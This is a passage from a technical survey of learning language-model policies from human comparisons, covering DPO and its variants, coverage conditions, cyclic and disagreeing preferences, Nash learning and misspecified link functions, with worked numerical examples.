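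With the estimated gap of 1.2, the learned policy's true reward is 0.037 higher than that of π*. Its penalised loss is still positive because the extra KL penalty is larger than the gain in reward.

For rewards with range R, the expected true rewards of π̂ and π* can differ by up to

R × √(penalised loss / (2β)).

If the penalised loss falls as 1/n, this limit falls only as 1/√n. Ji and colleagues also caution that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret.

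A different measure applies when people use the fitted reward to pick the single best response. In the two-response example, estimated gaps of 0.8 and 1.2 both rank the better response first, so neither estimate causes any loss. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the loss from choosing the top-ranked response can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons when the data come from the reference policy. Reaching a loss of ε then takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. In greedy online learning, the total of these losses stays bounded no matter how many rounds there are.

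Kang's result assumes that, under every candidate reward, the best response to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Kang defends this assumption as a focus on differences that users would notice. For a language model, however, changing one word of the best response often produces another that is almost as good, so the margin may be tiny or absent.

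## Learning a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model

The two-stage method fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it. For a language model, the second stage takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate responses throughout training and another network has to score them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed this stage by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Its method, DPO, rearranges the formula for the best penalised policy to express the reward in terms of the policy.

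### How the normalising constant cancels

Solved for the reward, as in the previous section, that formula reads

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + β log Z(s).

Z(s) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(s) is the same for both responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels:

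P(labeller prefers a to b) = sigmoid(β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − β log(π*(b | s) / π_ref(b | s))).

DPO puts a trainable policy π in place of π* and looks for the policy that makes the labellers' answers most probable. If w is the preferred response and l the other one, the loss for one comparison is

−log sigmoid(β log(π(w | s) / π_ref(w | s)) − β log(π(l | s) / π_ref(l | s))).

This is the logistic loss for fitting a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward.

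Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −120 to −118 and lowered that of the other from −115 to −116. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the policy assigns probability sigmoid(0.3) = 0.574 to the labeller's choice. The next training step pushes the two log-probabilities further apart, with a weight of 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. If the policy assigned that choice probability 0.95, the weight would be 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

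"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On the TL;DR summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

The same cancellation occurs if an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, replaces the KL penalty, and the resulting loss contains no reference policy. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show that this loss is the core of SimPO, another direct method. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and adds a fixed margin. It works well on fixed data, but when Çağatan and Akgün trained policies online with an entropy bonus, the policies often exploited the reward model.

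### When DPO and the two-stage method agree

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore loses no generality by representing rewards through policies. Both methods recover π* if the policy class contains it, the comparisons cover every response, and the data are unlimited.

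They can disagree when the policy class is too small. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with a long and a short response, and the reference policy picks each with probability 0.5. The long response is better by 3 on the first prompt and worse by 1 on the second. The policy has one adjustable parameter, which sets the same probability of giving the long response on both prompts.

With β = 1 and an accurate reward model, the two-stage method uses the average reward gap, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and gives the long response with probability sigmoid(1) = 0.731. DPO instead gives it with probability (0.953 + 0.269)/2 = 0.611, the average share of comparisons that the long response wins. DPO's penalised reward is 0.034 lower than the two-stage policy's, and more comparisons would not reduce this difference. The methods differ because the sigmoid compresses the large gap on the first prompt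 more than the small one on the second.

DPO does better if the reward model is too small instead. If the reward model had to assign the same gap to both prompts, it would estimate 0.45, and the two-stage policy would give the long response with probability 0.611 on each. DPO with an unrestricted policy would learn the correct probabilities, 0.953 and 0.269. So neither method is better under every kind of misspecification.

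With finite data, agreement also depends on responses outside the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the usual claim of equivalence requires the implicit reward to be correct for every prompt and response. Fitting a finite dataset can at best make that reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

### How probability moves to a response that nobody compared

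Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B with probability 0.495 each and C with probability 0.01. A's reward is 1 higher than B's and C's, β = 1, and labellers have compared only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Both policies in this table have the correct ratio, so they have the same loss.

| Policy | A | B | C | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
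| Best penalised policy | 72.7% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 0.62 |
| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | −3.76 |

The second policy's implicit reward for C is 6.4 higher than for A, although no labeller has seen C. A two-stage method also has no data about C, but it can limit how often its policy produces C by bounding the reward model's output. If the reward for C can be at most 1 higher than for A, the policy that maximises the penalised objective produces C at most 3.9% of the time.

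Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail even if its implicit rewards are nearly correct on average over the reference policy's responses. Their example has three responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. If the implicit rewards of the other two are both too low by 0.1, their probabilities add up to exp(−0.1/β) instead of 1, and the remainder can go to the third response. That remainder is 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. If the third response gets any probability, the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the penalised objective is minus infinity. They prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), another direct method.

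Moving probability to a response outside the data can also be correct. Suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the reward weights are (1, 10), so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. Labellers compare only the first two. The third differs from the second by the same feature vector as the second differs from the first, so a linear model correctly infers that it is better by another 4.5. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO gives the third response 98.9% of the time. Both compared responses become less likely, including the one that labellers preferred. (Song and colleagues use this example, but their printed weights, (10, 1), make the first response the best.)

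They confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where labellers compared only the first 50 responses. DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In another simulation, each of 500 responses had its own parameter, and the data covered only half of the responses. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, even though it had no information about their quality.

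### The coverage that offline and online methods need

Song and colleagues measure coverage by how much more likely a response can be under a learned policy than under the reference policy. If this ratio is at most C_glo for every policy and response, DPO's penalised loss is at most of order

C_glo × √(mean squared error of the implicit reward),

where the average is over the reference policy's responses. They call this global coverage and prove that DPO can fail without it.

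Without shared features, global coverage is impractical for a language model. C_glo must cover every policy, including one that always gives the same response, so it is at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

For the two-stage method, Song and colleagues replace C_glo with the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the learned policy's divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β, so the analysis can ignore policies farther away. This bound is never worse than DPO's and can be much better.

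However, Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can still be very large. As in the analysis of greedy sampling, it can grow exponentially with 1/β. Here it can reach exp(2R′/β), which is about 485 million for R′ = 1 and β = 0.1.

The comparison also assumes that the two-stage method's reward model has bounded outputs, but makes no corresponding assumption for DPO. Without that bound, the two-stage method could fail in the same three-response example. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. They also show that DPO gets the same guarantee if it first discards every policy whose KL divergence exceeds 2R′/β. The separation between the methods therefore comes from controlling the divergence on the policy's own responses, which does not require a separate reward model.

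The practical version, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty from responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels. The table shows results on TL;DR, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
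| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO in comparable experiments, so controlling the KL divergence explains only part of the advantage of online methods. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

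HyPO has to generate responses during training. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep training fully offline. They find the KL penalty too weak to prevent overfitting, so they change it. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO and needs the data to cover only a single target policy well.

The change follows from adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the penalty. Let z = π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s). The chi-squared divergence is the average of (z − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. For the new objective, the reward that makes π optimal is

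r(s, a) = β × (z + log z) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels as before, so the new loss is the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z.

This makes a large difference for rare responses. If implicit rewards can differ by at most 4 and β = 0.1, DPO's formula allows one response's ratio z to be exp(40) times another's. With the extra term, one response's z can be only about 40 higher than another's. In the earlier example of an overrated response, the reference policy gave C with probability 0.0001, and a single lucky win put C's estimated reward 4 above A's. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives C almost 100% of the time, while the best policy under the combined penalty gives C 0.4% of the time and A 99.6%.

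A short calculation shows how the extra term produces pessimism. Let C(π) be the average of z over the responses of policy π, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated value of π is at most

ε × √C(π) ≤ (β/2) × C(π) + ε²/(2β).

The chi-squared penalty already subtracts (β/2) × C(π), apart from a constant, so the penalised estimate overstates any policy's value by at most a small amount that is the same for all policies. As with pessimistic MLE, the loss depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy. If that policy is π*, the loss in true reward is of order β × C(π*) + ε²/β, which becomes ε × √C(π*) when β = ε/√C(π*).

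With ε = 0.01 and C(π*) = 100, the loss is of order 0.1, even if C(π) is in the millions for other policies. A KL penalty subtracts only the average of log z, which is too small to offset an error that grows with √C(π). Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that the standard two-stage method can't achieve a single-policy guarantee.

The calculation assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, including rare ones, and that the learned policy never produces a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Limiting the size of the implicit rewards helps meet the first condition because it prevents extreme values for responses that happen to be missing from the data.

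### Adding a supervised loss or an exploration bonus

Another way to keep DPO near the reference policy is to add a forward KL term, KL(π_ref, π). This term is an average over the reference policy's responses, so the learner doesn't have to generate any from the current policy. Minimising it is the same as supervised training on the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues list *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) among the papers that regularise DPO this way.

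In the table with A, B and C, the supervised loss is 0.86 for the best penalised policy and 3.09 for the policy that outputs C 90% of the time. Adding this loss to the DPO loss therefore breaks the tie in favour of the better policy. It does less to discourage small shifts of probability to responses outside the data, since moving 9.5% of the probability to such a response raises the supervised loss by only 0.1.

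When the learner can request new comparisons, it may want to try C. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), Xie and colleagues' method from the section on choosing comparisons, adds an optimism bonus to the DPO objective. Chen and colleagues describe the bonus as α times the highest penalised value that any policy could reach if the candidate reward were correct. The learner therefore favours rewards that fit the data and allow a high value.

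This highest value is the average of β log Z(s) over prompts. Since comparisons leave a constant in each prompt's reward undetermined, suppose the reference policy's responses have an average reward of zero. Averaging the formula for the reward over these responses then gives

β log Z = β × KL(π_ref, π).

The bonus is therefore the forward KL term with the opposite sign, and it lowers the probability of the reference policy's usual responses. In the example, it favours the policy that gives C 90% of the time. This would be harmful with fixed data, but in online learning the next comparisons will probably include C. If C loses, the DPO loss will lower its probability.

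XPO has a sample complexity guarantee for general function classes, and Xie and colleagues analyse it at the level of single tokens. The bound still contains the exponential factor in the reward range, because the proof converts errors in win probabilities to errors in reward by dividing by the slope of the sigmoid. Xie and colleagues conjectured that this factor might be unavoidable, but the later SE-POPO algorithm avoids it.

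### Coverage that improves between rounds

Many online versions of DPO have no exploration bonus. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why these versions can still learn much faster than offline DPO. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a labeller compares them, and the learner fits a new policy to this batch with the ordinary DPO loss. The new policy is closer to π*, so its responses are more informative about π* than the previous policy's.

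The analysis covers policies of the form

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(θ · φ(s, a)),

and measures error by the distance r between the learned θ and the θ of π*. A coverage coefficient describes how much more the features vary under π* than under the policy that generates the data. At distance r, it is at most exp(2r), which is 22,000 at r = 5 but only 7.4 at r = 1.

The squared error after each round is proportional to the coverage coefficient divided by the batch size. Suppose the coverage coefficient takes its worst-case value and the batch is just large enough to reduce r from 5 to 1 in the first round. A second and third batch of the same size reduce it to 0.018 and then to 0.007. If the learner had instead drawn all three batches from the reference policy, r would be about 0.58.

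Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method restricted to the reference policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to bring r below ε, where C is the coverage coefficient at the start. If W is the largest permitted length of θ and β is about 1/W, on-policy DPO needs on the order of

W²/ε² + C × log(W/ε),

apart from other logarithmic factors and the number of features. With W = 10, C = 22,000 and ε = 0.1, the offline requirement is 2.2 million comparisons, while the two on-policy terms come to about 110,000. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, but it concerns only the factor that multiplies C. On-policy DPO still needs a number of comparisons that grows as 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues' two-stage sampling has a similar advantage, since coverage affects only its first stage.

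The constants in the theorem are large. With ten features, halving the error in each round requires a batch more than a million times C, even if βW = 1. The exact factor also grows as exp(4βW), so the result relies on a limited reward range.

Kim and colleagues propose removing the dependence on C by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution chosen by optimal design, the method described earlier for selecting informative pairs. Two rounds are then enough. The learner can prepare the fixed half before training, but the current algorithm must compute a separate design for every prompt.

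On-policy DPO should also keep the original reference policy in the loss. If each round used the previous round's policy as its reference, the effect of the reward would compound across rounds. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the better of two responses that are equally likely under the original reference should have probability 0.731, but after five such rounds it would have 0.993.

In their experiments, a reward model labelled the pairs. On TL;DR, they compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes over the first round's data. On-policy DPO kept improving, while the offline version levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. But the on-policy version used five times as many labelled pairs, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better coverage and how much from more labels.

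On general chat, three passes of offline DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. On-policy DPO, starting from the same model, reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds.

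## Preferences that no single reward explains

Almost every guarantee so far assumes a single hidden reward that explains all the answers and a known link function. These assumptions can fail because preferences form a cycle, people disagree, or the link function is wrong. There are methods for handling each failure, but they achieve a weaker goal or require more from the labellers.

### Cycles and the von Neumann winner

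Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. This can happen even if every labeller is consistent. If a third of them rank the responses A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B, two of the three groups agree on each preference. Individuals can also have cyclic preferences, and Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence.

The Bradley-Terry model fits this cycle best with three equal rewards. It then predicts even odds for every comparison, and more data won't correct this. All policies have the same fitted reward, including one that always gives A, which loses to C two-thirds of the time.

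Without a reward, "best policy" needs another definition. The usual choice is the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. It maximises

the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Such a policy always exists if policies may choose responses at random. In the cycle, it gives each response with probability 1/3. Against A, it wins half the time when it gives A, a third of the time when it gives B, and two-thirds of the time when it gives C. The average is one half. The same holds against B and C.

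The table shows a less symmetric cycle, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The last column adds a KL penalty.

| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Share under the von Neumann winner | Share with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 16.7% | 38.7% |
| B | 35% | 16.7% | 12.9% |
| C | 50% | 66.7% | 48.4% |

If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks A first because of its large win over B. The von Neumann winner is a policy that mostly gives C, which beats A. No other policy can beat it on average, but one time in six it gives users B, which loses to A 90% of the time.

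If transitions are deterministic and a single reward explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy for that reward. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2016 result from voting theory that the von Neumann winner is the only solution satisfying two consistency conditions. Under one of these conditions, near-copies of an option don't change the outcome for the other options. This is useful for language models because they produce many near-identical responses.

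### Learning by playing a copy of itself

Wang and colleagues find a von Neumann winner in a sequential problem by turning the problem into a game between two players. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment and sees only that copy. When both have finished, a labeller compares the two trajectories, and the winner gets a reward of 1. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

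If the preference depends only on the final states, such as how clean two kitchens are, each player can run an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards an adversary chooses. For an environment with finitely many states, this takes a number of rounds of order

S²AH³/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 4 billion rounds, after which no opponent should win more than 55% of the time. Every round needs a human answer, whereas the preference-to-reward interface could stop asking once it knew the reward. For preferences over whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an optimistic maximum likelihood method. They leave open whether an ordinary single-player algorithm could find a von Neumann winner.

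Munos and colleagues brought the same idea to language models as Nash learning from human feedback. The learner estimates the probability that one response beats another, without assuming a reward, and looks for the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty for both players. As *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* sets it out, one player maximises and the other minimises

P(π beats π′) − β × KL(π, π_ref) + β × KL(π′, π_ref).

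This game has a single equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy π*. With the opponent fixed at π*, each response's win rate against π* acts as its reward. The formula from the section on the KL penalty then gives

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(P(a beats π*)/β).

The last column of the table gives the solution to this equation for a uniform reference policy. The penalty raises A's share from 17% to 39%, and C now beats the policy 52.6% of the time. Greedy sampling has logarithmic regret in this game too (see the earlier section on the penalty).

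A general preference model has many more unknowns than a reward, since 1,000 responses have 1,000 rewards but 499,500 pairs. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, reduce this number by assuming that the preference depends on the features of the two responses through

P(a beats b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where μ is a known link function. The matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score. If one feature is constant, the model includes Bradley-Terry with a linear reward as a special case.

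It can also represent cycles. Let A, B and C be equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with each response's coordinates as its two features, and let Θ = [0, 0.8; −0.8, 0]. Each response then scores 0.8 × sin(120°) = 0.69 against the next one around the circle. The sigmoid of 0.69 is 2/3, as in the first example.

Lee, Hong and colleagues prove that the penalised shortfall of the estimated equilibrium policy is at most of order

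(1 + 1/β) × squared error in Θ,

where the error is averaged over the policy's own responses. The shortfall is one half minus the policy's lowest penalised win rate against any opponent. When a policy plays a copy of itself, it wins half the time whatever Θ is, so errors in Θ matter only insofar as the strongest opponent differs from the policy. The penalty ensures that this difference is small whenever the shortfall is small, which makes the dependence quadratic. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, so fast rates do not require the KL divergence in particular.

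For greedy sampling, the resulting regret over T rounds is of order

d⁴(log T)²/(βC_min) or d²√(T/C_min), whichever is smaller.

Here C_min measures how well the available responses cover the feature space. With the 4,096 features of a small language model, d⁴ is about 280 trillion. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret grows as √T, but the bound replaces d⁴ with a power of r, where 2r is the largest rank that Θ can have. This bound still depends on C_min, so it helps only if the responses cover the feature space well.

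### When people disagree

A population can also have stable disagreements. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 3, and 40% prefer B by 5. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own reward. Pooling all answers, A wins

0.6 × sigmoid(3) + 0.4 × sigmoid(−5) = 0.574

of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.30. But the average reward difference is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, which favours B.

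The sigmoid causes this error because it compresses large differences. A preference of 5 produces only slightly more wins than a preference of 3, so the minority's stronger preference barely changes the overall win rate. If the preferences were ten times weaker, 0.3 and 0.5, A would win 49.6% of comparisons and the fitted reward would correctly favour B. The sigmoid is nearly straight over that range, so averaging probabilities gives almost the same result as averaging rewards.

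In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze the pooled fit for more than two options, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a separate reward for each option. Under these assumptions, the fitted rewards rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

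For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses A-B-C, 40% rank them B-C-A, and everyone always answers accordingly. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average win rate is 70%. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. If labellers never saw C, the fitted reward would rank A above B. The ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on which poor ones the labellers also compare.

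This also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 0.4, C's would be 0.5 and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one kind of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input. In one hypothetical case, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not see information about grants for low-income students. Training on pooled answers makes the chatbot leave out that information, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

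They propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and it detected that the two objectives conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread of scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The distribution only reveals disagreement, so someone still has to decide how much weight each group should get.

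Asking people for numerical scores instead of comparisons would avoid the problem in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on scores converges to the average reward. But people answer comparisons more reliably than they assign scores, which is the main advantage of comparisons.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility, in the worst case over populations. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the reward differences in the Bradley-Terry model are utility differences multiplied by a constant, so this constant equals the reward range R.

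The 60:40 example fits this framework with R = 5. The majority gives A a utility of 0.6 and B zero, and the minority gives B a utility of 1 and A zero. The average utilities are 0.36 for A and 0.40 for B, so a policy that picks A has a ratio of 0.40/0.36, or about 1.11.

The ratio can be much larger. Suppose R = 10, 90% of people prefer A by 0.23, and 10% prefer B by 10. A wins 50.2% of the pooled comparisons, but B's average utility is 4.8 times A's. The win rate would be the same if everyone preferred A by 0.006. If each person answers only one question, no method can distinguish these two populations, however many people take part.

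A method could hedge by choosing at random, but Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

(R/2) × (1 + exp(−R)) / (1 − exp(−R)),

which is 1.08 for R = 1 and 2.53 for R = 5. The table summarises their results for large R and unlimited data.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit on KL divergence |
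|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about R/2 | At least about R/2 |
| Nash learning | About R/2 | About R/2 |
| Standard RLHF and DPO | Between about R and order R² | At least exponential in R, or unbounded |

The unbounded case occurs when the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case distortion, and its bound doesn't depend on how the pairs are drawn or on the reference policy. This is a strong argument for Nash learning even if cycles are rare. But with only two options, it also follows the majority, so without a KL penalty it picks A in both examples above.

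Asking each person more questions does not automatically help. The lower bound still applies to any method, including RLHF and Nash learning, that meets a mild condition about not choosing an option that loses to all others. To benefit from the extra answers, a method would have to use information about who gave which ones. Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where each person's utility scale starts, which cannot be determined from comparisons.

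### Several imperfect sources

Disagreement is easier to handle if there is one correct objective and the labellers deviate from it. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that in every episode gets an answer from each of M sources, which could be people, reward models or automatic checks. For each source, the gaps between its preference probabilities and the correct ones add up to at most ω over T episodes.

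Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where such deviations could do the most harm. Its regret is of order

√(T/M) + ω,

apart from logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms in the worst case. By contrast, a learner that pools the answers as if they were all correct can have regret of order ω√T.

With T = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 20, the algorithm's bound is 50 + 20 = 70, while pooling can lead to a regret of 2,000. Increasing M from 4 to 100 lowers the bound to 30, but adding more sources can't lower it below 20.

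The guarantee is useful only if the deviations are small or temporary. A source that is off by 5 percentage points in every episode has ω = 500 after 10,000 episodes, so the average regret bound never falls below 0.05. Suppose the correct objective for the 60:40 population is the average reward, under which A should win 45% of the time. The majority's answers are then off by 50 percentage points and the minority's by 44, so ω is about half of T and the bound is almost uninformative. The theorem covers errors in judging a shared objective, but it doesn't resolve differences in what people want.

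### When the link function is wrong

Even if everyone shares one reward, the learner may assume the wrong link function. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, even if the learner knows every preference probability exactly (Lemma 2). In their example with three final states, state 1 beats state 2 with probability 0.7, state 2 beats state 3 with 0.8, and state 1 beats state 3 with 0.903. The sigmoid link function fits these probabilities, but a piecewise linear one, whose slope drops from 1 to 0.516 once the reward difference exceeds 0.3, fits them equally well.

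| Final state | Reward under the sigmoid | Reward under the other link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.386 | −0.3 |

The agent can either go to state 2 for certain or take a gamble that leads to state 1 with probability 0.61 and to state 3 with probability 0.39. (The published proof swaps these two probabilities, which makes the certain option best under both links.) The gamble is worth −0.024 under the sigmoid and +0.005 under the other link, so the best choice depends on which link is correct.

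Lemma 3 shows that a known link is not enough either if it has flat parts. Suppose labellers always choose the better option, so state 1 always beats state 2, and state 2 always beats state 3. The rewards could be 0.5, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −0.5. A gamble with equal chances of states 1 and 3 is worth −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second. Perfectly consistent answers determine the order of the options but not the size of the differences. The guarantee for the preference-to-reward interface therefore requires a known link with a minimum slope.

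### Improving a policy without knowing the link

Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* estimates only which of two policies is better, not by how much. Like their earlier policy gradient method, it tests random changes to the policy, but it uses a majority vote to decide whether each change is an improvement instead of converting the votes into a reward difference. It therefore needs the link function only to be smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing.

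But a majority can prefer the worse policy when outcomes are random. In Zhang and Ying's example, the old policy always earns a reward of 1. If the new policy earns 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, it averages 1.2. Yet it beats the old policy in only 36% of comparisons if labellers always pick the higher reward, and in 47.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. More votes would only make the algorithm more likely to update in the wrong direction. The example also shows that the von Neumann winner can differ from the policy with the highest average reward when transitions are random.

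The theory therefore assumes that a labeller can compare two batches of D trajectories by their average reward. With D = 100, the new policy wins about 86% of the time if labellers always pick the batch with the higher average. A labeller can reliably distinguish two policies only if their values differ by more than order H/√D. If the link function is linear, comparing single trajectories is enough, because the average win rate depends only on the policies' average rewards.

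After T updates with N pairs of batches each, the distance from a stationary policy, as measured by the size of the gradient, is of order

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √H/D^(1/4)),

where d is the number of policy parameters and σ′(0) is the slope of the link at zero. With H = d = 10 and the sigmoid's slope of 1/4, reducing each term to 0.1 takes 10,000 updates, 16 million questions per update and batches of 100 million trajectories, before constants and logarithms. No person could judge such batches. Like the earlier method, Sign-SZPO also guarantees only a stationary policy.

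Zhang and Ying's experiments were much less demanding. For each update, 101 simulated labellers compared a single pair of trajectories. The table shows the final return on two simulated robots. Every method except Sign-SZPO assumed a sigmoid link.

| Method | HalfCheetah, sigmoid | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, sigmoid | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
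| Earlier policy gradient method | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the true link was linear, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while the earlier method lost 388 and 248. The earlier method still learned well because a wrong link gives the wrong size for a reward difference but usually the right sign, so its updates usually go in the right direction with the wrong step size. The reward model with PPO did badly even with the correct link, so its low scores are weak evidence of how much a mismatch hurts performance.

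### Near-certain preferences

Even when the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions hold, its prediction for one pair can also change sharply when the preference for another pair changes slightly. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, trace this weakness to near-certain preferences.

For example, if A and C each beat B 99% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 50% of the time. Raising A's win rate over B from 99% to 99.5% raises that prediction to 67%. If both win rates were 60%, the same increase of half a percentage point would raise it only to 50.5%. This is another effect of the sigmoid's flat ends, where a small difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in reward.

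Xu and Kankanhalli also found this sensitivity in language models trained with DPO. They describe a trade-off between robustness and representing dominant preferences, such as a rule that the language model should almost never break. They suggest that models of choices among three or more options could reduce the sensitivity. Their analysis assumes that preferences follow the preference model exactly, which is only approximately true of trained language models, and it doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

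### When the Bradley-Terry model is good enough

Some uses of a reward model, such as picking the best of several responses to a prompt, depend only on the order of the responses. For these uses, the Bradley-Terry model can give the right answer even if its link function is wrong. Suppose all labellers share one reward and one increasing link function. A response with a higher reward then has a higher win rate against every alternative, and so a higher Borda count. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues then implies that the fitted rewards have the correct order, provided its conditions hold, including that all pairs are compared equally often.

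By the same theorem, the fitted rewards have a meaning even when no common reward exists. Gölz and colleagues point out that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a single Bradley-Terry model to the votes of many users, effectively rank language models by Borda score. This ranking shows which models win most often on average, but not which give users the highest average utility.

This defence is weaker for training with a KL penalty, because the best penalised policy depends on the size of the reward differences. In the example for Lemma 2, a win rate of 70% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.847 under the sigmoid and 0.2 under the other link. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and β = 1, the trained policy gives the better one 70% of the time under the sigmoid and 55% under the other link. Adjusting β can correct an error in the overall scale of the rewards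 but not in the shape of the link.

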